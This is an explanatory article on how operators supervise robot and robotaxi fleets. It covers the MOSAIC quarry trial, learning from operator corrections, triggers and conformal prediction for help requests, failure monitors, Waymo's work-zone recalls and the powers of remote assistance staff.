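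Each robot plans several points ahead and discounts later ones, multiplying a point's score by δ for each point that comes before it in the plan. With δ at 0.8, a point worth 10 to a robot counts as 6.4 if it comes third, so a teammate that could go there at once for a score of 7 takes it. The robot shares its scores and tries to claim the first point in its plan from a central register. It sets off if the claim succeeds; otherwise it records the failure and chooses again.

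This method is greedy, so it can miss the best plan for the robots as a group, but they can rerun it quickly when the operator moves a point or a robot breaks down. The operator can also influence the plan by adjusting the weights. After the wheeled robot, Husky, slipped on wet ground, the team set high penalties on long moves. Husky then chose nearby points and took its measurements near the starting area.

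The operator can intervene at three levels. At the mission level, they can create, move, assign or delete points. At the task level, they can send one robot to a position, trigger a prepared behaviour such as digging a trench with a leg, or supply information the robot is waiting for. At the driver level, they can control the robot's body or arm with a six-axis mouse. Each robot checks whether someone is driving it before it chooses its next point, and doesn't choose one if someone is.

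Robots start some of these handovers. For example, when a robot arrives at a measurement site, it sends a picture and suspends its other work. A scientist marks the exact spot on the picture, the operator adjusts the arm's position in three dimensions, and the robot takes the measurement.

### The quarry trial

Oberacker and colleagues tested MOSAIC in a Swiss quarry, over about 60 by 40 metres. The final run, in February 2025, lasted 40 minutes in snow and wet soil. The robot team had three scouts, which explored, and two "scientists", which carried instruments.

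One scout, Dodo, suffered water damage in the first two days of the campaign and took no part in the final run. The published results describe four working robots, although the paper's summary mentions five and a failure "during the mission". Dodo was the only robot that could propose rocks by itself, so without it the operator had to create those points by hand. Another scout, Spot, could not run its autonomous software at first because of a software and networking fault, so the team used it as a mobile camera while people worked on the problem.

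| Measure | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Task success ratio | 82.3% | Assigned measurements that the robots completed |
| Autonomy ratio | 86% | Autonomous time, as a share of autonomous time plus time under remote driving or troubleshooting |
| Operator workload | 78.2% | Mission time that the operator spent interacting with robots |
| Unscheduled manual operation | 8.45% | Mission time during which robots needed remote driving |
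| Robot downtime | 52% | Mission time that robots spent idle or planning |

The task success ratio is based on only 17 measurements, of which the robots completed 14. They completed 11 of 12 on the ground but only 3 of 5 on rocks. One more failure would have cut the overall ratio to 76%. Completed measurements were also not always useful, since wet soil left Husky's six with little scientific value.

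Richter, Oberacker and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework of Key Performance Indicators*, give the formula for the autonomy ratio:

autonomy ratio = 1 − IE/(IE + NT)

Interaction effort (IE) is the time an operator spends on a robot, and corresponds to interaction time. Neglect tolerance (NT) is the time the robot stays productive without the operator's attention, and corresponds to neglect time. Seven minutes of attention for every 43 minutes of autonomous work gives a ratio of 43/(43 + 7), or 0.86.

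In the trial, the team counted remote driving and troubleshooting as interaction, and counted planning and carrying out objectives as autonomous time. Planning also counted as downtime, accounting for 38.3 of its 52 percentage points. A robot that stands still while planning therefore raises both its autonomy ratio and its downtime. Part of this overlap is a recording fault, because Husky's software logged the robot as planning for 80.8% of the mission while it was working. Without Husky, downtime was still 37.8%, so an autonomy ratio means little unless downtime is reported with it.

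The operator was busy for about 31 of the 40 minutes. Remote driving took 31.4% of the mission, monitoring 27.3% and troubleshooting 19.5%. The robots were 86% autonomous, but that figure is an average over the robots, and their demands on the operator add up. Four robots that each need someone for about an eighth of the time take up half of that person's time before any monitoring. This limits fan-out, the number of robots that one operator can keep working.

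The workload figure is also an estimate. The team got it by reviewing video of the operator and the screens afterwards. Richter and colleagues call this method feasible but noisy, and recommend that software log the operator's commands instead. Besides the operator, the work involved scientists, who chose measurement spots at a second workstation, and safety staff on the site.

The robots varied widely in how much remote driving they needed. Dilly, a scout, needed it for 0.1% of the mission and Husky for 4.3%. Donkey, the legged scientist, needed it for 12.4%, mainly for fine positioning before measurements, and Spot for 17.0%. The team average of 8.45% obscures these differences.

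Oberacker and colleagues want software to keep a queue of open requests, so that the operator does not have to work out which is most urgent. They also recommend a second person for remote driving, because precise manual work makes it hard to keep track of the other robots. They next aim to run about ten robots with two or three operators. That would be roughly three to five robots per operator, compared with four in the quarry.

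Spare robots let the team continue after losing Dodo shortly before the run, but the operator had to take over finding rocks. The loss therefore affected the operator's workload more than the results. The team recommends at least three scouts for every two scientists, so that the scientists have enough explored ground to spread out over.

Communication caused much of the trouble. The team had set some messages to resend until they arrived, and over Wi-Fi these retries delayed other traffic. They now recommend sending messages once, without guaranteed delivery, on links between a robot and mission control. That suits remote driving, where a late steering command can be worse than a lost one. The robots also aligned their maps with each other only at the start. On a longer mission the maps would drift out of alignment, and a point the operator placed on the shared map could send a robot to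 the wrong spot.

### How corrections train a robot

Every time an operator takes over, they also show what the robot should have done. Engineers can train the controller on these corrections so that it needs less help later.

The simplest way for a robot to learn from people is behavioural cloning. A person drives the robot, the software records the camera images and the person's actions, and a neural network learns to copy those actions. Because good drivers rarely get into trouble, the training data contains few examples of it. If the robot drifts towards the kerb, its cameras capture views that were rare in training, so the network makes a worse choice and the robot drifts further.

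Suppose a cloned controller has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake at each decision, and a trip takes 1,000 decisions. If it recovers at once from each mistake, it should average about one bad decision per trip. If a mistake leaves it lost for the rest of the trip, it should average about 370.

Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell proposed a remedy in 2011 called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works as follows:

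1. Train a first controller on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let this controller drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train the controller again.
5. Repeat from step 2.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that the training data gradually comes to match the situations the learner creates. A controller that drifts towards kerbs collects examples of how to steer away from them. In the worst case, a cloned controller's expected errors grow with the square of the number of decisions, while DAgger's grow only in proportion to that number, provided the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes. *Physical AI* (2026) adds that DAgger's bound assumes the learner can fit the expert's answers in the situations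 it visits, and does not guarantee good performance from limited data.

The expert in DAgger can be an algorithm instead of a person. *IndustryNav* (2025) trains simulated warehouse robots this way, using A*, a standard path-finding algorithm. It warns that a controller trained on a few warehouse layouts may not work well in unfamiliar ones.

The original procedure is awkward with a human expert because the expert has to label every situation while the half-trained robot keeps driving, however badly. Later variants require less work from the expert, and they differ in whether the human or the robot starts the correction.

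In HG-DAgger, the human initiates the switch in control. An expert watches the robot, takes over when it struggles, and demonstrates a recovery. The software learns only from these demonstrations. Letting the expert take over suits a real robot better because the expert can prevent a crash, but it requires the expert to watch all the time.

In ThriftyDAgger, the robot starts the switch to human control by asking for help when a situation is unfamiliar or when it estimates that it is likely to fail. Thresholds keep these requests within a budget. The operator doesn't have to watch constantly, but the robot may ask at the wrong moments. *Reward-DAgger* (2026) tested ThriftyDAgger and a similar method on robot arms and found that both frequently asked for help during runs that were going well, especially early in training. Its own method, which triggers requests using a general-purpose model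 that estimates progress, rarely did so.

Fleet-DAgger, which Ryan Hoque and colleagues introduced in 2022, extended the idea to many robots with few supervisors. It uses a priority rule to assign supervisors to robots at each moment. Their corrections train one controller that the whole fleet shares, so correcting one robot can help all the others.

### Results on pavement robots and a robot dog

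In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) trained a four-wheeled Coco delivery robot and a legged Unitree Go2 from scratch. Five times a second, the controller chose a speed and a turning rate, which a person with a joystick could override. When the person did so, the software learned to score their action at +1 and the action the robot had chosen at −1. It passed these scores back to earlier moments, so the robot also learned to avoid situations that lead to an override.

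Training took less than 15 minutes in all, including about seven minutes of supervision that covered 2,000 decisions. The team then tested the delivery robot in a corridor, with 20 trials of each skill, and compared it with a controller cloned from the same amount of human demonstration.

| Skill | Learned from interventions | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Driving straight | 100% | 25% |
| Passing fixed obstacles | 85% | 50% |
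| Avoiding a walking person | 90% | 45% |
| Emergency stop | 100% | 60% |

In a separate task, the Go2 had to follow a person round a sharp turn that nobody had demonstrated in training. It succeeded every time, whereas the cloned controller always failed. The gain is large, but the corridor was only 20 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, and the robot hit one fixed obstacle in seven, which is too many for use on a street.

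He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Imitation to Alignment*, worked on longer routes and started with a much better controller, trained partly on 300 hours of remote driving from 281 pavement robots. They then tuned it on a small set of interventions, teaching it to prefer each correction to what it had been about to do. On 16 real routes totalling about 2.8 km, human control fell from 2.0% to 1.2% of the distance, or from roughly 56 metres to 34. Interventions per kilometre fell by 52%.

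Their simulations show that corrections can also make a controller worse. A path planner stood in for the human expert, and the starting controller completed 42% of its runs. Tuning with the team's method raised this to 55%, while HG-DAgger, with the same amount of correction data, lowered it to 31%. With HG-DAgger, collisions fell from 43% to 24%, but the robot left the pavement in 30% of runs, up from 1%, apparently because it had learned to avoid obstacles by driving off the edge.

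The team's method differs by also keeping the controller close to its original behaviour. When He and colleagues removed that constraint, the success rate fell to 29%, which suggests that the constraint matters more than the corrections. Interventions cover only moments of trouble, so a controller that learns too much from them can lose its ability to drive normally.

*Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion* (2026) adds examples of recovery to the training data. On a 400-metre route, its robot needed four interventions, compared with 19 and 11 for two versions of an earlier system. At that rate, the 900-metre trip in the delivery example would still need nine. Bolei Zhou's group at the University of California, Los Angeles produced all three of these studies and AURA, so the results need confirmation from other laboratories and from working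 fleets.

An operator's failure to intervene is also hard to interpret. Peng and colleagues treat an action as acceptable if nobody overrides it, which is reasonable when one person is watching one robot with a joystick in hand. It is much less reasonable for an operator like the one in the quarry, who was driving one robot while three others worked. Such an operator will miss some mistakes, and the software will learn to treat them as acceptable. A company that trains its robots on operators' corrections therefore needs to record when someone was watching each robot, as well as when they stepped in.

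## How a robot detects that it needs help

Operators cannot catch every mistake, so each robot needs its own way to detect when it needs help. Engineers define triggers, which are conditions that make the robot's software request help. Every trigger misses some problems, so a robot needs several.

### Triggers based on the robot's own operation

The simplest trigger is the lack of a feasible path. The planner searches the map, finds no route that clears every obstacle and reports a failure. This needs no extra computing, because the planner has to search anyway, but it depends on the map being right. A robot whose map shows an open doorway as a wall will ask for help it doesn't need. It is more dangerous for the map to omit a hazard such as wet concrete or a closed lane, because the planner then finds a path through it and doesn't trigger a request for help.

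A progress check compares the distance covered with the time taken. It catches robots that can plan but make no progress, such as those using NavDP in the simulated deliveries. The time limit is hard to choose because a short one triggers a help request at every long red light, while a long one can leave a robot blocking a dropped kerb for minutes. A progress check also misses a robot moving quickly in the wrong direction.

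Software can detect sensor faults by checking whether each sensor is still sending data, whether its readings are physically possible and whether different sensors agree. For example, if the wheels have turned enough to travel ten metres but the camera images have hardly changed, the wheels are probably slipping. These checks don't detect when a working sensor has a poor view. Waymo issued a recall in November 2026 after a collision in which one of its robotaxis had followed a police officer's directions at a junction before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

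A robot can also ask for help when it is about to leave its operational design domain. It compares its position, the time and the weather with the limits its makers set. This check misses any condition the robot cannot measure and any exception that occurs inside the domain.

Detecting a problem helps only if the robot then responds suitably. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars on faster roads that detected a flooded lane they might not be able to cross, and slowed down but did not stop. While Waymo worked on a permanent remedy, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, according to a letter from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. These changes kept cars away from some floods but did not improve how they responded when they encountered one.

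### Triggers based on learned models

Many neural networks attach a confidence to each of their possible outputs, and a robot can ask for help when the highest confidence is low. This catches cases where the network splits its confidence between two answers, but it misses confident mistakes, such as labeling a plastic barrier as open pavement with 99% confidence.

An unfamiliarity trigger compares the current sensor data with data from training or earlier successful runs, and requests help if the difference is large. Unfamiliar things are often harmless. A delivery robot that meets its first carnival costume, for example, can drive round it. The trigger can also miss dangerous situations made up entirely of familiar things. Cones, lane markings and parked lorries are all common in training data, but the danger in a work zone depends on how the crew has arranged them.

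The most direct trigger is a prediction that the task will fail. Developers train a monitor on recordings of successful and failed runs to estimate whether the current run looks more like a success or a failure. Training requires examples of failure, which are expensive and sometimes dangerous to collect, and the monitor may miss a kind of failure that has not happened before. ThriftyDAgger combines this trigger with one based on how unfamiliar the robot's situation is.

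### When asking is worth the cost

A trigger that estimates the probability of failure needs a threshold. The robot should ask for help when the expected loss from acting alone exceeds the loss from asking plus the expected loss from an operator's error.

Let p be the probability that the robot fails if it acts alone, C the cost of that failure, A the cost of asking, and e the probability that the operator's answer leads to the same failure. Acting alone has an expected cost of pC, and asking has an expected cost of A + eC. The robot should therefore ask when

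pC > A + eC, or equivalently p > A/C + e

If a failure costs 1,000, asking an operator costs 5 and operators err 0.2% of the time, the robot should ask for help whenever its probability of failure exceeds 5/1,000 + 0.002, or 0.7%. It should therefore ask even when it is 99% sure of succeeding.

The threshold depends on what could go wrong. If the worst outcome is a cold meal that costs 20 to replace, the threshold rises to about 25%. A delivery robot should therefore ask for help when it has a 2% chance of hitting a cyclist but not when it has a 20% chance of being late, so it needs a separate estimate for each kind of failure. However serious the failure, the threshold never falls below e, because the robot gains nothing by asking an operator who is more likely to be wrong than it is.

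The rule leaves out a third option, stopping, which has its own cost. It also doesn't account for the rise in A when operators are busy and requests queue. Operators probably make more mistakes on the hard cases that robots send them than on average. If they get 2% of those cases wrong, the threshold in the first example rises from 0.7% to 2.5%.

Estimating p, the probability that a decision fails, is the hardest part. Suppose a developer wants to check that decisions rated at 0.7% really fail that often. If the estimate is correct, 1,000 such decisions will average seven failures, but chance alone could easily produce anything from three to twelve. The developer needs many thousands of recorded decisions to tell a good estimate from one that is wrong by half.

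### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that avoids part of this problem. It turns a model's confidences into a set of plausible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, even if the confidences are unreliable. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) used it in *Robots That Ask For Help* to decide when a robot should ask a person what to do. Their system, KnowNo, uses a large language model as the planner. The model writes four possible next steps, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each of the five options a confidence.

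The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect calibration examples, which are situations typical of the robot's work, and have a person mark the right action in each. Ren and colleagues used 400.
2. Give each example a score of 1 minus the planner's confidence in the right action. A high score means that the planner thought the right action unlikely.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate, ε. Sort the N scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, as the threshold q. With 400 examples and an ε of 15%, this is the 341st score.
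4. In a new situation, keep every action in which the planner's confidence is at least 1 − q.
5. If exactly one action remains, carry it out. Otherwise, ask a person.

Suppose q is 0.8, so an action needs a confidence of at least 0.2 to stay in the set. The delivery robot at the skip might give 0.55 to using the opposite pavement, 0.30 to following the pedestrians into the road, 0.10 to waiting and 0.05 to the rest. Two actions remain in the set, so the robot asks for help. On a clear pavement, it might give 0.96 to carrying on, and would carry on without asking.

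The guarantee comes from ranking the new situation's score among those of the 400 examples. If the situation is drawn from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 401 possible positions. The chance that it is no higher than the 341st-lowest example score is therefore at least 341/401, or just over 85%, and in those cases the set contains the right action. This guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, so Ren and colleagues tighten the threshold slightly to be 99% sure that their particular 400 examples reach the target.

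The steps of a multi-step task are not independent, because each action changes the situations that follow. Ren and colleagues therefore treat the whole task as one example and score it by the planner's lowest confidence in the right action at any step. The guarantee then covers the whole task.

The method assumes that new situations come from the same distribution as the calibration examples, which is least likely to be true for exceptions. For example, examples collected in summer do not represent snowy conditions. The guarantee is also an average over all situations. If 1% of a robot's decisions involve roadworks, it could get every one wrong and still meet a 95% target.

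KnowNo's error rate limits the share of all tasks that fail, whereas the cost rule's threshold applies to each situation separately. A limit of 0.7% would require at least 142 calibration examples. With exactly 142, q would be the highest score among them, so the robot would keep every action it rated at least as plausible as the lowest-rated correct answer in those examples. It would probably ask for help most of the time.

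### What KnowNo achieved in 2023

Ren and colleagues first tested KnowNo on a simulated robot arm with ambiguous instructions, such as to move "a few" blocks. When the target success rate was 85%, KnowNo came closer to it than the alternatives did. One alternative, asking the language model whether it was certain, worked well at some success rates but didn't let the user choose the rate.

The researchers then tested two physical robots. An arm sorted toy food over several steps, with a target of 75%, and an arm on a mobile base handled objects in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%. The main comparison method, Simple Set, adds options in order of confidence until their combined confidence passes a limit. The researchers set that limit so that both methods would choose the right plan equally often.

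| Test | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food sorting | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Food sorting | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Food sorting | No help | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen | No help | 62% | 51% | Never |

Help roughly doubled the success rate in food sorting, and KnowNo needed less of it than Simple Set did. The help rates are high partly because the researchers deliberately made the instructions ambiguous, and partly because the language models of the time were far weaker than today's. A poor planner can keep the guarantee by asking for help more often. When the team replaced the main model with the weaker GPT-3.5, the system still chose the right plan often enough, but it asked for help in 86% of kitchen tasks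 instead of 67%.

In the kitchen, the robot chose the right plan in 87% of tasks but completed only 76%, because the guarantee covers the choice of action and not its execution. The guarantee also assumes that the person always answers correctly and that the planner receives an accurate description of the scene. If perception leaves the barriers out of that description, the planner can confidently choose to drive straight on.

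### Failure monitors from 2025 and 2026

KnowNo asks before the robot acts. Newer monitors watch it during the task, which lets them catch failures of execution as well.

*SAFE* (2025) presents a monitor for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The paper reports that when such a model was failing, its internal activity looked similar across different tasks. The monitor uses a small neural network, trained on recordings of successful and failed runs, to turn this activity into a running failure score. It takes less than a millisecond per decision. If the score crosses a limit, the robot can stop, back up or ask for help.

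*SAFE* uses conformal prediction to set the alarm threshold, but calibrates it on successful runs only. The guarantee therefore limits the share of successful runs that set off an alarm, but does not cover how many failures the monitor catches. It also holds only for runs like those used in calibration, so it may not apply to a new task.

The developers compared *SAFE* with other signals in simulation. The figures below are the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen failed run higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

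| Signal | Tasks used in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence in its own output (best version on new tasks) | 56% | 62% |
| Unfamiliarity, using the LogpZO detector | 80% | 71% |
| Consistency of successive plans (fast version) | 74% | 74% |
| Similarity to past successes and failures (best version) | 81% | 74% |
| *SAFE* (simpler of two versions) | 81% | 78% |

Confidence was barely better than guessing, which is strong evidence against relying on it alone. The unfamiliarity detector lost nine points on new tasks, even though the developers had adapted it to learn from failures as well. *SAFE* did best but still ranked more than a fifth of pairs in the wrong order. The comparison is approximate because the confidence and consistency methods did not work with all the models tested.

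A monitor called Sentinel, from the thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), runs two checks in parallel. One compares successive plans where they overlap in time, since a robot whose plans keep changing is probably in trouble. The other gives a vision-language model a description of the task and uses it to watch for failure, which can catch a robot whose plans are consistent but wrong. Together they detected over 97% of failures in simulated and real tasks for mobile robots with arms. That figure doesn't measure how often Sentinel raises false alarms, so evaluating it also requires a false-alarm rate.

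The consistency check did much worse in *SAFE*'s tests, at 65% on new tasks, but those tests sampled only 10 plans at each step instead of the original 256. Sampling even 10 made the larger models 1.5 to 2.2 times slower, so a method that suits a small controller can be impractical on a large one.

Timing matters as much as accuracy. On average, *SAFE* could raise an alarm early in a run, sometimes before the moment when a person judged that the run had failed. In two examples on a real arm, however, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped from its grip. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) aims to warn earlier. Its monitor estimates the current risk from camera images, then predicts how the robot's next action would change that risk. A vehicle needs this kind of forecast more than an arm on a table does, because it should ask about a closed lane before entering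 it. None of these three monitors has yet been shown to work for driving in traffic.

### Why most help requests can be false alarms

A monitor's accuracy in a laboratory is a poor guide to how many of its alarms will be real on the street. *SAFE* collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each task on a real robot arm, but exceptions are much rarer in a working fleet.

Suppose one situation in 1,000 is a true exception, and a detector catches 99% of these but also raises a false alarm in 1% of ordinary situations. In 100,000 situations, the detector catches 99 of the 100 exceptions and raises 999 false alarms among the other 99,900. Of the 1,098 help requests, only 99, or 9%, are real.

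Catching all 100 exceptions would hardly change that share. Cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to about 50%, so once a detector is fairly sensitive, reducing false alarms helps the operator more than catching more exceptions. The number of false alarms also depends on how often the robot checks. A 900-metre trip at walking pace takes about 11 minutes, and a detector that checked every second with a 1% false-alarm rate would call for help about six times on an uneventful trip. In practice, successive judgements are related, so the alarms would come in clusters.

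By the cost rule, these requests are still worth sending, because a 9% chance of a real exception is far above the 0.7% threshold. But an operator who gets ten false alarms in every eleven requests may start approving them without looking. Then e rises to equal p, and asking adds cost without preventing any failures.

A second check can filter the requests. Suppose it passes 95% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones, and its errors are independent of the first detector's. The operator then receives 144 requests instead of 1,098, and 65% of them are real. The filter discards 954 requests, including about five real exceptions. A discarded request has a 0.52% chance of being real, which is below the 0.7% threshold, so the filter is worth having. If a failure cost 2,000 instead of 1,000, the threshold would fall to 0.45% and the robot should send those requests. A robotaxi should tolerate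 more false alarms than a delivery robot because a missed exception costs more.

### Waymo's entries into freeway work zones

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 incidents in spring 2026 in which the company's robotaxis drove into freeway lanes that road crews had closed. Six were in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, when cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned work zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo attributes the May incidents to software that failed to recognise the work zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

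Passenger Elliot Slade described a ride that month in ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026). The car first tried to merge into other lanes, then went through the cones and "sped up straight away". A highway patrol car followed, with someone shouting at the Waymo to stop.

It is not publicly known whether any of these cars asked for help. Waymo does not mention any requests in its account, before or after the cars entered the closed lanes. The causes it gives suggest that the usual triggers could easily have failed. The cars had a path and were making progress, and a car that has not recognised a work zone cannot request help because of it. Waymo's remote staff only respond to requests, so they would probably not have noticed the problem either. A car that recognised the zone but gave priority to another hazard had the information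 it needed to ask for help, but it may not have had time, since a car at 65 miles per hour covers about 290 metres in ten seconds.

Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and finished updating their software on 29 June. The new software was better at recognising work zones, gave them more priority and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Slowing on a suspicion is sensible under the cost rule, because it causes little delay and gives an operator time to answer. In the first version of the recall report, filed on 17 June, Waymo mentioned only "additional operational protocols" besides software. The July version includes changes to "enable more Remote Assistance capability" if a car enters a freeway work zone. This suggests that remote staff could previously do less for a car in that position, but it does not show whether the cars had called them.

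After the June update, Waymo's cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. These counts do not show whether the update reduced the incident rate, because calculating the rate requires the number of work zones the cars passed in each period.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a department spokesperson cites three cars that entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another that appeared to try to bypass a highway patrol traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind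 it. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past. Here too, it is not public whether the car asked for help.

Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and, on 19 November, filed a recall that Rivers puts at 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents and was still working on a permanent fix in late November. Waymo must show that its cars can safely handle work zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions before they can return to California's freeways, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

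Some of the warning could come from outside the car. Scott Moura, a transport researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told ABC7 that agencies doing roadworks feed data into exchanges that connect to vehicles. A car with that data could avoid a planned closure, or request help with it, without having to recognise the cones. The data would not help with a traffic break, which police can start at any moment.

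## What a help request asks and what the operator may do

When a trigger fires, the robot's software has to put its problem as a question to someone who was not watching. The fullest public account of how companies do this comes from developers of robotaxis and self-driving lorries. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator, asked seven of them about their remote staff: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. The first of the published replies is *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). The companies were answering a critic and had reason to stress how little their operators can do. All seven refused to disclose how often operators step in, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by Markey's office.

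### One request from trigger to closure

AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* describes a typical case. Construction equipment blocks a driverless car's lane, and temporary lines lead onto the shoulder. The software can read the lines, but it requests confirmation before following them because the road rules usually forbid driving on the shoulder.

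A car must stay safe while it requests help. Motional's cars come to a controlled stop or make another safe manoeuvre, and most of their requests come when they are stationary or moving very slowly. Waymo's cars keep driving and making decisions while they wait for an answer. According to Waymo's letter, they resolve the "vast majority" of requests before an agent answers. They also request help in some situations where they could confidently proceed, so many of their requests serve mainly to check a decision the car could make itself.

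The car then sends data. The ISO (2025) standard for remote support of low-speed automated vehicles lists vehicle telemetry, the state of the driving system, readings of the surroundings, audio and video, and passenger status. Motional's cars also send a proposed plan, which at the blocked lane would be a path along the shoulder.

The wording of the question affects how much work the operator has to do. In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, distinguishes several jobs that remote staff do. He calls answering a specific question "Decide & Approve". "May I follow these lines onto the shoulder?" is a question of this easier kind. If the request amounts to "what do I do now?", he calls the job incident response, because the person has to work out what the problem is as well as solve it.

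Next, software finds an operator. Waymo matches each request with an available agent who is certified for that type of request. Tesla's operators watch a queue of requests but can connect to a car only when the software assigns them one. Zoox tracks how busy its centres are and can move a session between centres, call in more staff or offer fewer robotaxis.

Because the operator has not been at the scene, the screen has to supply the missing context. Zoox's tool shows what the car's sensors detect, including sound, and what the car plans to do. From the planned path, an operator can notice, for example, that the car has interpreted the lines correctly but plans to rejoin the lane too early. Motional's agents can see outside the car but have no access to cabin cameras or audio. Tesla's agents can talk to riders who ask for help.

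Once the operator answers, the car checks the answer against current conditions. May Mobility's software can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion, and its system blocks expired commands. Resolving a single exception can take more than one exchange. In an example from Waymo's letter, a car delayed following a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. When the road cleared, the car backed up to make space, the agent proposed merging again, and the car merged.

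The Waymo agent then returns to a shared pool, usually within seconds, and the record of the exchange is kept. Aurora starts recording when a specialist opens the assistance tool and links the session to that person's identity. May Mobility adds each proposal to the vehicle's log, opens a ticket for review and records agents' screens. It does not keep the raw data it streamed to the agent, so the screen recording may be the best evidence of what the agent saw. Tesla audits a selection of sessions every week. Motional trains on plans that operators have reviewed, much as the pavement-robot researchers trained on corrections.

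A useful log also includes the requests nobody answered and the suggestions the car rejected. Without them, an engineer cannot tell whether the car requests help too often or whether its checks work.

### Six kinds of answer

An operator's possible answers can be ranked roughly by authority, meaning how much of the robot's movement the operator determines. The table shows these answers for the delivery robot that met a skip and barriers across the pavement.

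| Answer | At the skip | What the robot still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Confirms that the barriers are solid | What to do about them |
| Approval of a plan | Accepts the robot's detour by the opposite pavement | When to cross, how fast to go, whether it is safe |
| Suggested path | Draws a different route, through a car park | How to follow it, and whether to |
| Short low-speed move | Tells it to back up one metre, off the dropped kerb | Whether the space behind is clear |
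| Direct control | Steers it past the barriers | At most, when to brake in an emergency |
| Field staff | Sends someone to carry it | Nothing |

Some help requests need only a yes or no. Waymo's simplest are about whether a car is empty or clean, while others concern the road. *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) describes a case in Austin, Texas, where the remote assistant was asked, "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant's wrong answer led the car to pass a stopped bus illegally. The car still does the steering after a yes or no, but a wrong answer can do more harm than a metre of remote driving.

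**Approval of a plan.** Motional's agents mainly approve the car's plan or suggest an alternative. If a pick-up area is congested, an agent might propose two lane changes in a row to get round the blockage. May Mobility's agents approve choices that would take the car outside its pre-approved driving behaviour. Approval is quick because the software has already made the plan, but an operator who sees only one plan may not think of a better one.

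The questions change as the software improves. In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles. By early 2026, after the cars became better at changing lanes and avoiding objects, the share was about 6%. These are shares of all interactions, so they don't show whether the total fell.

**A suggested path.** Waymo's agents can propose a path around an obstacle, and Tesla's can change a car's path, waypoints or destination. SAE International's *J3016* (2021) classifies choosing a destination as dispatching, not remote assistance, even when the same person does both. It is useful to log the two separately because a new destination may have nothing to do with an exception.

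**A short low-speed move.** Tesla's operators can "nudge" a car a short distance forwards or backwards. Waymo has built a tool for cars that have stopped partly in the traffic lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

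Waymo describes this as prompting the car and says it has never used remote driving. But the agent starts the movement and the steering angles are fixed, so the car has much less freedom than when it follows a suggested path, which makes the tool very close to remote driving.

**Direct control.** Of the seven companies, only Tesla describes a general power to drive the car remotely. In its letter, Tesla calls this the "final escalation maneuver". When everything else has failed, an operator can use it to move a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. The operator can take over only at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits the car to 10 mph. Elsewhere in the letter, Tesla is stricter and says direct input begins only from a standstill. The car also limits acceleration, and it checks the connection and its own condition before accepting commands.

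Aurora took the opposite approach and designed its lorries so that nobody can steer, brake or accelerate them remotely, including an intruder who gets into the network. But when advice fails, someone has to travel to the lorry. If a vehicle only needs to move out of a junction at 10 mph, Tesla's arrangement could clear the road much sooner, provided its limits work as intended.

**Field staff.** If Motional cannot resolve a situation remotely, the car stays in its minimal risk condition and the company may send someone nearby. Waymo's Event Response Team arranges towing and deals with police and riders after a collision. Koopman also includes gig workers who close doors that passengers have left ajar. Field staff have the most authority over the robot, because its software cannot prevent it from being towed.

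Some powers fall outside this order because they do not direct movement. For example, Tesla's operators can unlock doors and reboot systems. A reboot at the wrong moment could still leave a car stranded, so operators need separate rules for when they may use it.

### Matching powers to people

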